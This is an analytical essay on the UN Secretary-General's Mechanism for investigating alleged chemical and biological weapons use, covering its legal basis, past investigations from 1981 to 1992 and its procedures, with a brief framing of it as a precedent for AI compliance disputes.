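# The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological weapons use, and what it offers as a model for AI compliance disputes

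## What the mechanism is and the law it rests on

The UN uses the Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons (UNSGM) to investigate whether someone has used a chemical, biological or toxin weapon. Toxins are poisons, such as ricin, that living organisms make. Any UN member state can ask for an investigation.

Suppose shells land on a border town and people start to choke and convulse, though hardly any have wounds. The government writes to the Secretary-General, giving the time and place and enclosing hospital notes and perhaps a shell fragment. If he finds the report credible, he sends a team of specialists whom governments have nominated in advance. They examine patients, question witnesses and doctors, and collect soil, blood and bits of metal. Laboratories that governments have also nominated test the samples. The team writes up its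 findings, and the Secretary-General reports them to every member state. The UN last carried out such an investigation in 2013, in Syria, where the team confirmed that chemical weapons had been used. It has never used the mechanism for a suspected attack with a disease.

The General Assembly gave the Secretary-General the job of ascertaining "the facts of the matter". An investigation does not end in a trial, and states decide what to do with the facts.

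States that sign an international agreement on AI may well accuse one another of breaking it, and somebody will then have to establish the facts, quite possibly without a corps of inspectors. The UNSGM has investigated alleged chemical weapons use since the 1980s with borrowed experts and laboratories, which makes it an obvious precedent to study.

### A ban without inspectors

UNSGM teams investigate alleged breaches of a rule much older than the UNSGM. The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925 and in force since 1928, forbids its parties to wage war with poison gas or bacteria. It bans only use, so a state could join it and go on making gas.

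Customary international law also binds states, whether or not they have signed a treaty. It consists of rules that states generally follow and regard as law. *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024), a report from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, counts the ban on using biological weapons among these rules. The UNSGM's mandate covers possible violations of the Geneva Protocol "or other relevant rules of customary international law", so a state can be investigated even if it never joined the Protocol.

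The Protocol has no means of finding out whether someone has broken it. New Zealand's representative, Mr Martin, made this point on 25 November 1980 in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament (UN General Assembly, *Verbatim Record of the 43rd Meeting*, 1980). He called the Protocol "a signpost no authority could overlook" but said that it had no system of control behind it and made no provision for investigating allegations. He cited a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which had found only a few well-documented cases of chemical or bacteriological warfare since 1925 and many more allegations for which the evidence was inconclusive or nonexistent. He said investigators had looked into a few of these allegations, sometimes "under auspices of debatable impartiality".

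Martin argued that permanent machinery for investigation would deter states from using the weapons. He also thought it would restrain governments from making false complaints, and that a falsely accused state could use it to clear its name. In 1992 Armenia asked for a UNSGM investigation to refute an allegation by Azerbaijan.

### From a single inquiry to a standing procedure

In 1980 Martin introduced a draft asking the Secretary-General to conduct one impartial investigation into current reports of chemical warfare, with the help of medical and technical experts. The draft did not ask for permanent machinery, and Martin did not get it that year. The sponsors were New Zealand, Canada, France, West Germany, Norway, Spain and Turkey, and they had in mind a panel of up to five people, preferably from neutral or non-aligned countries. The draft named no country, though American spokesmen were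 talking about Soviet troops in Afghanistan and Vietnamese forces in Cambodia and Laos, according to The Christian Science Monitor's report *UN panel calls for inquiry into use of chemicals arms*.

Viet Nam's representative, Vo Anh Tuan, told the committee that the United States had written the draft and was hiding behind its allies, that the purpose was to slander the socialist countries, and that the sponsors had left out the largest chemical campaign of the period, the American use of herbicides in Indochina. Martin had already argued that this use was extensively documented and nobody denied it, so an inquiry would have nothing to establish. Vo Anh Tuan also objected that the sponsors were asking the United Nations to amend the Geneva Protocol, a treaty, by resolution. This objection has some force if an investigation counts as a new obligation on the states that signed in 1925. It has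 much less if the Assembly is only asking its own Secretary-General to gather facts, which is the form the sponsors chose.

The committee passed the draft by 62 votes to 17, with 32 abstentions. On 12 December 1980 the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 35/144C by 78 votes to 17, with 36 abstentions, according to the official entry for the UN General Assembly's *Chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1980).

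Two years later France introduced a more general text, titled "Provisional procedures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol". The draft, reproduced in full in the UN General Assembly's *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1982), already contained most of today's mechanism. The Secretary-General would investigate information from any member state about a possible violation, keep lists of experts and laboratories available at short notice, and devise procedures for investigating quickly. The sponsors presented this as a stopgap, "pending eventual formal arrangements", because the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva was then negotiating a chemical weapons treaty that would have its own verification.

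The Soviet Union objected to that overlap. Its delegate, Shustov, called the proposal "dubious machinery" that would let anyone go on poisoning the atmosphere of the treaty negotiations (UN General Assembly, *101st Plenary Meeting*, 1982). The Assembly adopted it on 13 December 1982 as resolution 37/98D, by 86 votes to 19 with 33 abstentions. The country-by-country list for the UN General Assembly's *Provisional procedures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva protocol* (1982) shows that Syria voted against and Iraq abstained. By 1984 UN experts were looking into Iran's complaints of Iraqi gas attacks, and three decades after the vote Syria's government was among those that requested the 2013 investigation.

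Those complaints did much to change the politics. According to Jakob and colleagues, drawing on an earlier history by Littlewood, both superpowers at first opposed sending experts to Iran. Moscow thought the Security Council alone should decide on investigations, and Washington hoped Iraq would win the war. But the experts repeatedly confirmed chemical attacks, public pressure grew, and the superpowers apparently reconsidered. On 30 November 1987 the Assembly adopted resolution 42/37C without a vote, meaning no state insisted on one. The official title of the UN General Assembly's *Measures to Uphold the Authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (1987) continues "and to support the conclusion of a chemical weapons convention", so the Assembly now treated the investigations and the treaty as supporting each other.

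Under the 1987 resolution, 42/37C, the Secretary-General investigates reports from any member state of possible chemical, biological or toxin weapons use and promptly tells all member states the results. The word "provisional", which was in the 1982 resolution's title, was dropped. UN bodies disagree about which resolution began the mechanism. UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, dates it to 1987, while the BWC Secretariat's *Mechanisms Available to States Parties to Investigate the Alleged Use* (2004) gives 1982 as the year the Secretary-General received the mandate. Either date is defensible. The core request to the Secretary-General hardly changed between the two resolutions, but the Soviet bloc opposed it in 1982, and it had no declared opponents in 1987.

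The Security Council followed on 26 August 1988 with resolution 620, which arose out of the Iran-Iraq war but was worded generally enough to apply anywhere. The Council encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate such allegations promptly. According to the summary in UNODA's *Key Documents for the Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*, it also decided to consider "appropriate and effective measures" immediately if anyone used chemical weapons unlawfully in future, taking the Secretary-General's investigations into account. This commits the Council only to consider measures, and only for chemical weapons, but it is the one place in the founding texts where investigators' findings are linked to a possible consequence.

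In 1984 a first group of consultants produced procedures for running an investigation. In 1988 the Secretary-General appointed six experts, from Bulgaria, Egypt, France, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States, to develop them further. They could not finish that August, so the Assembly gave them more time, and they unanimously approved their text in August 1989. The text, known as the Guidelines and Procedures, has about ninety paragraphs and nine appendices, and covers an investigation from the first report of an attack to the team's final report. It is printed as an annex to the UN Secretary-General's *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989), UN document A/44/561.

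The experts wanted investigators to reach the scene quickly. They recorded that they had argued most about how to define the conditions that would make an on-site investigation obligatory, and how to get the strongest possible commitment from states to receive one while respecting their sovereignty. They solved neither problem legally. They thought any state "should" permit an investigation on its territory when asked, but they acknowledged that acceptance was at the discretion of the Secretary-General and the states affected, so they wrote every provision as a recommendation. The Secretary-General was also cautious, noting in his covering report that he could not judge every technical aspect of the experts' work.

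The General Assembly endorsed the Guidelines and Procedures on 4 December 1990 in resolution 45/57C, again without a vote. They still apply. In 2006 the Assembly encouraged the Secretary-General to update them along with the lists of experts and laboratories. In 2007 UNODA convened two meetings of experts, who revised the appendices to reflect developments in biology.

The prohibition on use is binding law, and a state that gasses a town breaks it however the General Assembly votes. The procedure for establishing a breach has less legal weight, because it rests on Assembly resolutions, which do not bind member states, and on guidelines that their own drafters framed as advice. The advantage of relying on the Assembly is that, as Jakob and colleagues stress, the Secretary-General can launch an investigation without the Security Council's approval, so none of the five permanent members can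 veto it.

### Who investigates what today

The treaty anticipated in the 1982 resolution, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), came into force in 1997. It bans chemical weapons entirely, including their possession, and it created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has its own inspectors. Resolution 42/37C had already called in 1987 for a review of the Secretary-General's role in chemical cases once a convention existed, and the 1989 Guidelines and Procedures provide for him to cooperate with the convention's organs.

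The OPCW now investigates alleged chemical attacks, but the Secretary-General can still act if the case relates to a country outside the CWC, and he should do so in cooperation with the OPCW. This exception is narrow because the CWC has 193 member states. It applied in 2013 to Syria, which had not yet joined the convention. Syria joined after the sarin attack on Ghouta that August. The OPCW then took over later allegations there, and the UNSGM has not been used since.

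The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975 and with 187 member states in November 2024, prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons. The ban does not mention use, although members have repeatedly affirmed that they regard use as effectively prohibited too. The convention has no inspectorate. From 1994 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have added verification, including a way to investigate alleged attacks, but the talks collapsed.

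A BWC member that suspects a violation has two routes under the convention itself. Under Article V, it can call for consultations. States have held formal consultative meetings twice, in 1997 after Cuba accused the United States of spreading a plant pest over Cuba, and in 2022 after Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activities. Neither meeting reached a definite conclusion, and it is hard to see how either could have, since a conclusion required consensus and both the accuser and the accused took part. Under Article VI, a member can complain to the Security Council, which may then investigate. As of a 2004 review by the BWC Secretariat, no state had used this route. Jakob and colleagues think the Council is generally unlikely to agree on such an investigation.

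UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* describes the UNSGM as "the only international mechanism" for investigating an alleged biological attack. The mechanism is legally separate from the BWC, and a state need not belong to the convention to ask for an investigation. At their 1996 review conference, BWC members nonetheless reaffirmed a political commitment to cooperate fully with the Secretary-General's investigations of alleged use. In recent years UNODA has prepared mainly for biological cases, the one kind the mechanism has never handled.

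### What the mandate leaves out

The mandate covers only alleged use, not development or production. A government that believes its neighbour is producing anthrax in a plant disguised as a vaccine factory cannot get a UNSGM team sent there, however good its intelligence, unless someone has allegedly used a weapon. Russia's 2022 accusations fell outside this mandate because they concerned activities in laboratories, and states discussed them at the BWC's consultative meeting.

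The Secretary-General also cannot compel anyone to cooperate. A team needs the consent of the host state, the state where it will work, and nothing in the founding texts lets investigators enter without it. In the first investigations, in 1981 and 1982, the accused governments refused, and the experts never reached the alleged sites.

The mechanism has no standing team of inspectors either. UNODA, its custodian, keeps the roster of nominated experts and laboratories, writes to member states for new names, coordinates training with governments and international organisations, and maintains contact with a task force of the other UN departments that a mission would need. The experts who would go on a mission and the laboratories that would test their samples belong to member states, and the Guidelines and Procedures ask the nominating governments to equip their experts as far as they can.

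## The investigations of 1981 to 1992

Jakob and colleagues count five UN investigations before the one in Syria. Two looked into American allegations about Indochina and Afghanistan in 1981–82, one ran from 1984 to 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, and two took place in 1992, in Mozambique and Azerbaijan. Only the Iran–Iraq investigation confirmed that anyone had used chemical weapons.

Five cases are very few to generalise from. According to UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations*, only the two 1992 cases came under the current Guidelines and Procedures before Syria. Every confirmation before 2013 therefore came from specialists the Secretary-General sent before those rules existed.

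### Yellow rain

The first allegations came from the United States, which accused the Lao and Vietnamese militaries of using chemical and toxin weapons against the Hmong, a people of the Lao highlands. It also accused Vietnam of using chemical weapons in Cambodia and the Soviet Union of using them in Afghanistan. Hmong refugees said that a yellow substance, which became known as "yellow rain", fell from the sky and made people ill. American officials said samples of it contained mycotoxins, which are poisons made by moulds.

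The Secretary-General planned to send experts to Laos, Cambodia, Vietnam and Afghanistan. None of the accused governments would cooperate, so the experts could not inspect any of the alleged sites. According to Jakob and colleagues, the experts pointed to the "possible use of some sort of toxic chemical substance in some instances" in their final report of December 1982, but could not determine whether anyone had used chemical weapons.

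Most specialists now think the yellow spots were bee droppings. The spots on the leaves and twigs that refugees handed over were full of pollen, and the grains had lost their protein, as they do when bees digest them. Wild honeybees in South-East Asia leave their nests in swarms and defecate in flight, which produces a shower of yellow drops. Other laboratories that looked for mycotoxins mostly found none. Jakob and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which Robinson and other independent experts concluded from public information alone that the incidents probably had a natural cause.

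The United States never formally withdrew the accusation, and a few researchers still defend it. Their best argument is that bee droppings can explain the spots but not the deaths and bleeding that refugees described. I don't think anyone can settle this now. A doctor in the villages at the time might have settled it, but the host governments kept the UN's experts out.

### Iran and Iraq: what the first team found

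On 3 November 1983, Iran first complained to the UN of Iraqi chemical attacks. The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, proposed a broader mission that would also examine damage to civilian areas and establish each government's position on the conflict. In March 1984 he sent four specialists to Iran to investigate the chemical allegations. By then several countries were treating Iranian casualties, and their medical authorities had not ruled out chemical weapons.

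In his covering note to the United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984), the Secretary-General relied on the humanitarian principles of the UN Charter and the moral responsibilities of his office. He did not cite the General Assembly's 1982 resolution. Iran's Permanent Mission to the United Nations says in its *Letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2002) that Iraq refused to receive the specialists and objected to their going to Iran at all. The letter is one party's account, but it quotes the UN reports at length.

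The four specialists were a Swedish chemist, a Spanish army doctor, an Australian defence scientist and a Swiss colonel who ran his country's chemical defence division. They arrived in Teheran on 13 March. The Iranians told them that Iraqi aircraft had bombed Hoor-ul-Huwaizeh, an open stretch of desert in the war zone, that morning. The specialists reached the site at 2:30 the next afternoon, about 27 hours after the reported attack, and found a leaking, unexploded bomb.

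Volunteers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards removed the damaged fuse, at some risk, and drew off liquid while the specialists watched. The specialists packed the samples and took them to Teheran, where detector paper indicated mustard gas, an oily liquid that blisters skin and lungs. They sent one sample each to defence laboratories in Umeå, Sweden, and Spiez, Switzerland. The Swedish laboratory found that its sample was more than 98 per cent mustard gas, and the Swiss laboratory found just under 90 per cent. Both also tested for mycotoxins, the poisons at issue in the yellow rain dispute, and found none.

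The bombs' design and the patients' injuries supported the same conclusion. The bombs had thin steel walls and an explosive charge running down the middle, which suited them to spraying liquid but would have made them poor high-explosive bombs. The Spanish doctor, Manuel Dominguez, examined 37 patients and four people with milder injuries. The team attributed the blistering and burns it saw to mustard gas and wrote that only blistering agents could produce such a pattern.

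The evidence for a second agent was weaker. On 18 March, the day before the team left, the Iranians showed it a liquid that a Revolutionary Guard had collected from a bomb that reportedly fell on 17 March. The specialists asked to see parts of the bomb, but the Iranians said there was no time to fetch them. The team therefore had no chain of custody (an unbroken record of who has held a sample) linking the liquid to the weapon. The Swedish and Swiss laboratories both identified the liquid as tabun, a nerve agent, but the Swedish laboratory found over 75 per cent tabun and the Swiss about 50 per cent.

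Six patients whom the specialists saw that day had symptoms of nerve-agent poisoning, including sweating, tremors and tightly constricted pupils, and two had abnormally low levels of the enzyme that nerve agents block. These signs corroborate the laboratory result, since a planted sample would not have made soldiers ill. The specialists confirmed both agents without giving a level of confidence, and said they could not determine how widely either had been used.

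Assessing the report in 1984, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, considered the attack at Hoor-ul-Huwaizeh conclusively verified and thought the evidence lent substantial credence to Iranian allegations about at least six others.

### From confirming use to naming Iraq

The 1984 team did not say who had dropped the bombs. The Secretary-General had asked whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran and, if so, which type and how much. He had not asked for attribution, meaning a finding on who carried out an attack. The report records that Revolutionary Guards described three Iraqi aircraft, a MiG, a Sukhoi and a Mirage, but presents this only as their testimony.

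The Security Council was no more specific. It met for ten minutes on 30 March 1984, according to its *2524th Meeting* (1984). The president read out a statement in which the members strongly condemned the reported use and called on "the States concerned" to keep to the Geneva Protocol.

In April 1985 Dominguez visited Iranian casualties in hospitals in Belgium, West Germany and Britain. The inquiry needed no visit to the battlefield because the patients had been brought to Europe. According to *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war*, he concluded that mustard gas had injured Iranian soldiers in March and thought hydrocyanic gas might also have been used. The Council, which now named the victims but still not the attacker, said it was appalled that chemical weapons had been used against Iranian soldiers.

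After visiting Iran from 26 February to 3 March 1986, the specialists named Iraq as the attacker. *Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists* reports their unanimous conclusion that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons against Iranian forces many times. The agent was mainly mustard gas, with nerve gas on some occasions. Pérez de Cuéllar repeated the finding in his covering note. On 21 March the Security Council said it was profoundly concerned by the specialists' conclusion about Iraqi forces and condemned "this continued use" of chemical weapons as a clear violation of the Geneva Protocol (UN Security Council, *Note by the President of the Security Council*, 1986).

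I suspect the specialists named Iraq in 1986 more because evidence had accumulated than because of any single new finding. In 1984 they already had aerial bombs, Iranian casualties and witnesses who described Iraqi aircraft. By 1986 a second field mission and Dominguez's hospital visits supported the same conclusion, and refusing to name the attacker would have looked odd. Iraq still would not let them in, so they relied entirely on evidence from the Iranian side of the front.

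The same four specialists went back in April 1987. According to a United Nations report on that mission, they found that Iraqi forces had again used chemical weapons and that Iranian civilians were now among the injured. In a Teheran hospital they saw a four-year-old girl less than two hours before she died from mustard gas.

This time the specialists also worked in Iraq, where they examined soldiers with chemical injuries. They found mustard gas in soil around Basra but no bomb fragments or craters to show how it got there. They reported the Iraqi injuries without saying that Iran had caused them. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1987) likewise named a user only for the attacks on Iranians.

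CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, records a rumour that the 1987 team came across Iraqi Kurds whom Iraqi forces had gassed, but left them out of its report because they fell outside its remit. The chronology says someone passed the information to the Secretary-General's office by other means. This is only a rumour, but such an omission would fit a mandate to investigate a war between two states.

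### Halabja and the last months of the war

In mid-March 1988 aircraft dropped chemical weapons on Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops had just taken. Iran put the dead at around 5,000 and asked for an investigation. The Secretary-General sent one doctor to Iran, again Dominguez, who confirmed that patients there, many of them civilians, had chemical injuries.

On 5 April Iraq accused Iran of using chemical weapons around Halabja and asked for a mission of its own. Dominguez was in Geneva writing up his findings when the Secretary-General asked him to go on to Iraq, according to a United Nations report from that month.

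A single doctor examining patients could establish that they had chemical injuries, but he was badly placed to establish whose bombs had caused them. The Permanent Mission of Iran to the United Nations blames political expediency in the Security Council for the decision to send only one doctor. It says some members wanted to prepare an arms embargo against Iran and did not want a finding against Iraq. Iran had an interest in making this claim, but the decision is hard to explain on technical grounds, since the UN had sent a four-man team with chemical and munitions expertise to investigate much smaller attacks. Jakob and colleagues note that Iraq later admitted gassing Halabja.

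The Council's language also softened. In Resolution 612, adopted in May 1988, the Council said it expected both sides to refrain from using chemical weapons in future. Its statements over the previous two years had named Iraqi forces, but the resolution treated the two governments alike. The Council also called on states to control exports of chemicals that could go into such weapons, a practical step that did not penalize Iraq.

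According to a United Nations report of July 1988, Iran complained on 19 May of new attacks and blamed the international community for failing to impose effective punitive and preventive measures. The two specialists who went to Iran that July confirmed that chemical attacks on Iranian forces were continuing and said they were becoming more frequent. Their finding, as quoted in Iran's 2002 letter, does not name the attacker. The Security Council responded with resolution 620, which condemned the use of chemical weapons in the conflict and promised to consider measures in future cases.

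Four years of confirmed findings did not stop the attacks. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that Saddam Hussein and many Iraqis believed chemical weapons had saved the country in the war with Iran. Condemnation alone will not deter a government that believes this.

In its last complaint, on 3 July 1988, Iraq alleged that Iranian forces had used chemical weapons on 20 June and 1 July, according to the United Nations' *Rapport de la mission envoyée par le Secrétaire général* (1988). This time Iraq let specialists in, and they saw nine patients with limited mustard injuries and some grenades that Iraq said it had captured from Iran.

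Some of the grenades were rusty and leaking, and none bore markings that identified their origin. A portable detector reacted to the crates, but laboratory analysis of liquid from one grenade found no chemical warfare agent. The specialists did not confirm an Iranian attack. In its 2002 letter, Iran suggests that Iraq staged the evidence. The quoted findings are compatible with that claim but do not prove it.

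### Mozambique, 1992

On 16 January 1992, between 300 and 400 Mozambican government soldiers advanced on a RENAMO rebel base near the South African border, found it deserted and passed through. A few kilometres further on, something exploded above them and gave off dark smoke. About 15 minutes later, soldiers began to complain of heat, chest pain and severe thirst. Some tore off their clothes, others became confused, and several could not walk.

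The government asked for a UN team on 27 January. Before sending one, the Secretary-General asked for more information and waited for preliminary results from Swedish experts, who had gone to Mozambique in early February at the government's request. The first members of the UN team arrived on 23 March, 67 days after the explosion and eight weeks after the request. This account comes from the United Nations' *Report of the Mission Dispatched by the Secretary-General* (1992).

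The symptoms fitted an agent that acts like atropine, a drug that dries the mouth, widens the pupils and, in high doses, causes delirium. BZ, a military chemical designed to incapacitate people, was the obvious candidate. But severe heat stress can produce many of the same symptoms, and the men had been marching with little water in January, which is summer in the southern hemisphere. The specialists also thought an attacker planning a chemical strike would be unlikely to fire only one round, though they could not exclude it.

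The team's visit to the site did not help much. Two soldiers identified the place, which was further south than the team had expected, but they had no satellite positioning equipment to confirm the location. Reports of enemy activity cut the visit to an hour and a half. The team collected soil, vegetation, rifle slings and a piece of rifle stock.

Laboratories in Sweden, Switzerland and Britain tested the samples and found no BZ. The British laboratory screened for 20 chemical agents and found none. It did find an insecticide in a control sample from the garden of the British embassy in Maputo, which shows that its method could detect an unusual chemical in Mozambican soil.

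The experts had finished their report on 1 April, before the results came in. They wrote that without analytical data they could not conclude that anyone had used a chemical agent, and that because of the delay it might no longer be possible to find traces of one. The later negative results could mean either that no agent was used or that its traces had disappeared. When he forwarded the report, the Secretary-General said that the kinds of weapon seen in the conflict so far could not entirely explain the casualties, and the evidence supports little more than that.

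Two of the three experts had already investigated the incident for the Mozambican government. They disclosed this, and their earlier work gave them useful knowledge of the case, but appointing them was a weakness in a procedure valued for its independence. In this case, the experts did not reach the conclusion the government wanted.

### Azerbaijan, 1992

The other 1992 investigation began when the accused state, Armenia, asked the Secretary-General to examine Azerbaijan's allegation that it had used chemical weapons. According to Jakob and colleagues, the team found no evidence of use. New Zealand's Martin had foreseen in 1980 that an accused state might make such a request.

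An impartial team investigated Azerbaijan's accusation and found no evidence for it. That is weaker than finding that no chemical attack took place, but it left the accusation unsupported. Armenia's request for the investigation was itself some evidence of innocence, even before anyone took a sample, because a government that knew its army had used gas would have been foolish to take that risk.

### Do access and speed explain the results?

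The table lists the missions described above. The delay is the time from the alleged attack, or from the latest one the team examined, to the team's arrival.

| Investigation | Who asked | Access | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indochina and Afghanistan, 1981–82 | United States | Accused governments refused | No site visit | Inconclusive |
| Iran, March 1984 | Iran | Iran agreed, Iraq refused | About a day | Mustard gas and tabun confirmed, no user named |
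| Patients in Europe, April 1985 | Secretary-General's initiative | Hospitals only | Weeks | Mustard gas confirmed, no user named |
| Iran, February–March 1986 | Iran | Iran agreed, Iraq refused | Attacks continuing | Use confirmed, Iraqi forces named |
| Iran and Iraq, April 1987 | Iran | Both agreed | Not given | Use confirmed, Iraqi forces named |
| Iran and Iraq, March–April 1988 | Iran, then Iraq | One doctor, patients only | Under three weeks in Iran | Chemical injuries confirmed |
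| Iran, July 1988 | Iran | Iran agreed | Six weeks or more after the May attacks | Continuing use confirmed |
| Iraq, July 1988 | Iraq | Iraq agreed | Under five weeks | Iranian use not confirmed |
| Mozambique, March 1992 | Mozambique | Host agreed, 90 minutes on site | 67 days | Inconclusive |
| Azerbaijan, 1992 | Armenia | Investigation took place | Not given | No evidence of use |

Host consent and speed arguably explain these results better than scientific method does. The best evidence is that the same two laboratories, Umeå and Spiez, analysed the Iranian samples in 1984 and the Mozambican ones in 1992, and their methods are unlikely to have got worse in between. They identified mustard gas in the Iranian liquid, drawn from a bomb a day after an attack, but found nothing in the Mozambican soil, collected more than two months after one.

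An investigation's speed is better measured from the latest attack than from the first complaint, though. The UN took over four months to get a team to Iran after the first complaint, twice as long as it took to reach Mozambique after that country's request. But the attacks on Iran continued, so the team arrived in time to investigate the latest one. An equally slow response to a single incident can fail.

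Consent also matters less than access to evidence, though the two usually go together. In 1985 Dominguez confirmed the use of mustard gas without visiting Iran or Iraq, and researchers explained yellow rain without entering Laos.

Scientific method explains the results that consent and speed cannot. In July 1988 Iraq consented and the specialists arrived within weeks, but they did not confirm the attack because the physical evidence was poor and the laboratory found no agent in the grenade. In Mozambique the difficulty was partly medical, since mustard gas leaves distinctive blisters, whereas the effects of an atropine-like agent such as BZ look much like heatstroke. An earlier team might have found BZ, or it might have found nothing and left the question open. The Swedish experts who arrived three weeks after the explosion did not settle it either.

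Access to fresh evidence seems nearly necessary to confirm an allegation, and what investigators can conclude from that evidence depends on their method. I would not put much weight on any more precise conclusion, because all the confirmations come from one war and mostly from the same few specialists, who named only one attacker.

Treating consent as a cause is also a problem because governments have some idea of what investigators will find when they decide whether to admit them. Iran let the UN in because its soldiers were being gassed. Iraq kept the specialists out while it was the accused and invited them once it had accusations of its own. No government in these cases admitted a team to its own territory to examine an accusation against its own forces.

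## Who can start an investigation and who can stop one

An investigation starts only after a state reports an attack and the Secretary-General decides to send a team. Paragraphs 16 to 33 of the Guidelines and Procedures cover both steps. The host government can still turn the team away.

Only a UN member state can make the report that starts an investigation. Villagers who believe their own army gassed them cannot start one themselves, and neither can a rebel movement, an aid agency or a newspaper, however good its evidence. They need a government to make the report for them. Any member state can do this, even if it was not the victim, as the American complaints about Laos showed, and it does not need the permission of the state where the attack happened.

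### From a letter to a decision

Appendix I of the guidelines, whose current version is in UNODA's *Updated Appendices to the UNSGM Guidelines & Procedures*, lists what the letter should contain under fifteen headings. The reporting state first explains what made it suspicious, such as an explosion or an outbreak of a disease that does not normally occur in the area, and gives a timeline. It then describes the site, with coordinates, terrain and weather, and how the agent arrived, whether in bombs, rockets, shells or sprayers, through infected insects, or in food and water. It gives the numbers of dead and hospitalised, their symptoms, the treatments tried and how patients responded. Similar headings cover animals and crops.

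The state should also list any samples and test results, and explain how it documented the sampling. If the attack took place on its own territory, it should say what it can offer a team: transport, refrigerated storage, interpreters, a safe route in and a contact who can be reached by phone at any hour.

A state has to provide all this only "as far as possible", so a letter with few details still counts as a request. The state may name a suspect but does not have to. A government can therefore report an attack without formally accusing anyone, though neighbouring governments will usually know whom it suspects.

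The Secretary-General then assesses the report. The 1989 text, as published by the UN Secretary-General, suggests that he consider how sufficient, conclusive and credible the information is, but it sets no standard of proof. "Conclusive" is an odd test at this stage, since a government with conclusive evidence would have little need for an investigation. If the report is vague, he should ask the reporting state for clarification, which it should provide within 24 to 36 hours. He can also use information from other governments.

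The Secretary-General can call on expert consultants to advise him on the legal, scientific, military and logistical sides of a report. They are senior specialists whom states propose and he chooses for their personal abilities. They are separate from the qualified experts who go into the field. He may appoint one consultant or a group, or decide without them.

If possible, he should decide within 24 hours of receiving the report, and the team should leave within 48 hours of his decision. This three-day timetable is hard to reconcile with the rest of the procedure, because one round of questions to the reporting state can take more than a day. In practice the UN has taken much longer. Mozambique waited eight weeks for its team in 1992. In 2013, as Jakob and colleagues note, five months passed before a team left for Syria.

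The drafters expected a Secretary-General to refuse a well-supported request only in "extraordinary circumstances". They described three situations in which he might not send a team to the site:

| Why no team goes to the site | What he should do | Who receives his reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The report is still unclear after the state has answered his questions | He may close the case | The state or states that reported |
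| Too much time has passed, or another technical factor rules out an objective inquiry | He may close the case, with an evaluation of the report | All member states |
| He cannot secure safe access | He looks for evidence in neighbouring countries; failing that, he evaluates the report and any samples sent with it, noting that he could not verify them | All member states |

The drafters did not list a host government's refusal separately, so it presumably falls under safe access, as fighting does. A refusal therefore need not end the inquiry. If refugees have crossed a border, a team can examine them there, as one might have done with the Hmong who left Laos. The Secretary-General should also keep following events and send a team later if an opportunity arises.

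When the Secretary-General finds a report too weak to investigate, only the state that submitted it has to be told why. This protects the accused government from publicity over a flimsy allegation, but it also means a Secretary-General could quietly drop an awkward case by calling the evidence unclear, and other governments might never learn that a state had asked for an investigation.

### What holds the Secretary-General to these rules

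Very little legally obliges the Secretary-General to investigate. The drafters meant every provision of the guidelines as a recommendation. Even under the firmest one, he "should" investigate whenever his own evaluation of the information indicates that an investigation is justified. A state that disagrees has no appeal under the guidelines, but it can complain to the General Assembly or make its evidence public.

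He has less freedom to ignore the mechanism altogether. In resolution 42/37C the Assembly asked him to investigate reports from member states, and the UN Charter obliges him to perform the functions it entrusts to him. He can reject a report he finds unconvincing, but he can hardly refuse to consider any reports at all. The duty to give reasons also constrains him, at least when he has to send them to every government.

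Political pressures may matter more. A Secretary-General who wants a second term needs the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto. He also depends on governments for experts, laboratories and much of the equipment. Even so, Pérez de Cuéllar sent specialists to Iran in 1984 although both superpowers had opposed it, and he won a second term two years later. His case shows that a Secretary-General can act on a report that powerful states would rather ignore, though one case cannot show that doing so is safe.

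It is less clear whether the Secretary-General can act without a report from a state. The General Assembly asked him only to respond to such reports. But in 1985, before the procedure existed in its present form, Pérez de Cuéllar sent Dominguez to European hospitals on his own initiative. A successor could cite that precedent, though a report from a government would be a stronger basis for an investigation.

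### Why the Security Council does not vote

The Security Council has no formal part in the procedure. Under the guidelines, the Secretary-General is to keep its resolutions "in mind". Jakob and colleagues think he would probably consult its members before launching an investigation, but that would be a political choice.

A UNSGM investigation needs no vote, and so cannot be vetoed, because the investigators have no power to compel anyone. The General Assembly has asked the Secretary-General to gather facts, and his team enters a country only if the government lets it in. Under the Charter, the Security Council can require a government to admit inspectors, but any of its five permanent members can veto that decision.

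The Council can still ask for an investigation. At their review conferences in 2006, 2011 and 2016, BWC members invited the Council to ask the Secretary-General to investigate alleged use of biological weapons if it thought this necessary. They meant this as an additional way to start an investigation. States have disagreed since 2020 about whether it should become the only way for members of the convention.

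### Russia's proposals

In November 2020 Russia submitted a draft resolution on the mechanism to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. One paragraph reaffirmed the BWC conferences' invitations to the Security Council. Another provided that any report to the Secretary-General from a BWC member "must be considered and addressed" within the framework of that convention. Two more encouraged states to assess the mechanism's effectiveness and asked the Secretary-General to collect their views and report back. These summaries come from the UN press release on the meeting, *Approving 5 Drafts, First Committee Remains Divided over Disarmament Approaches*.

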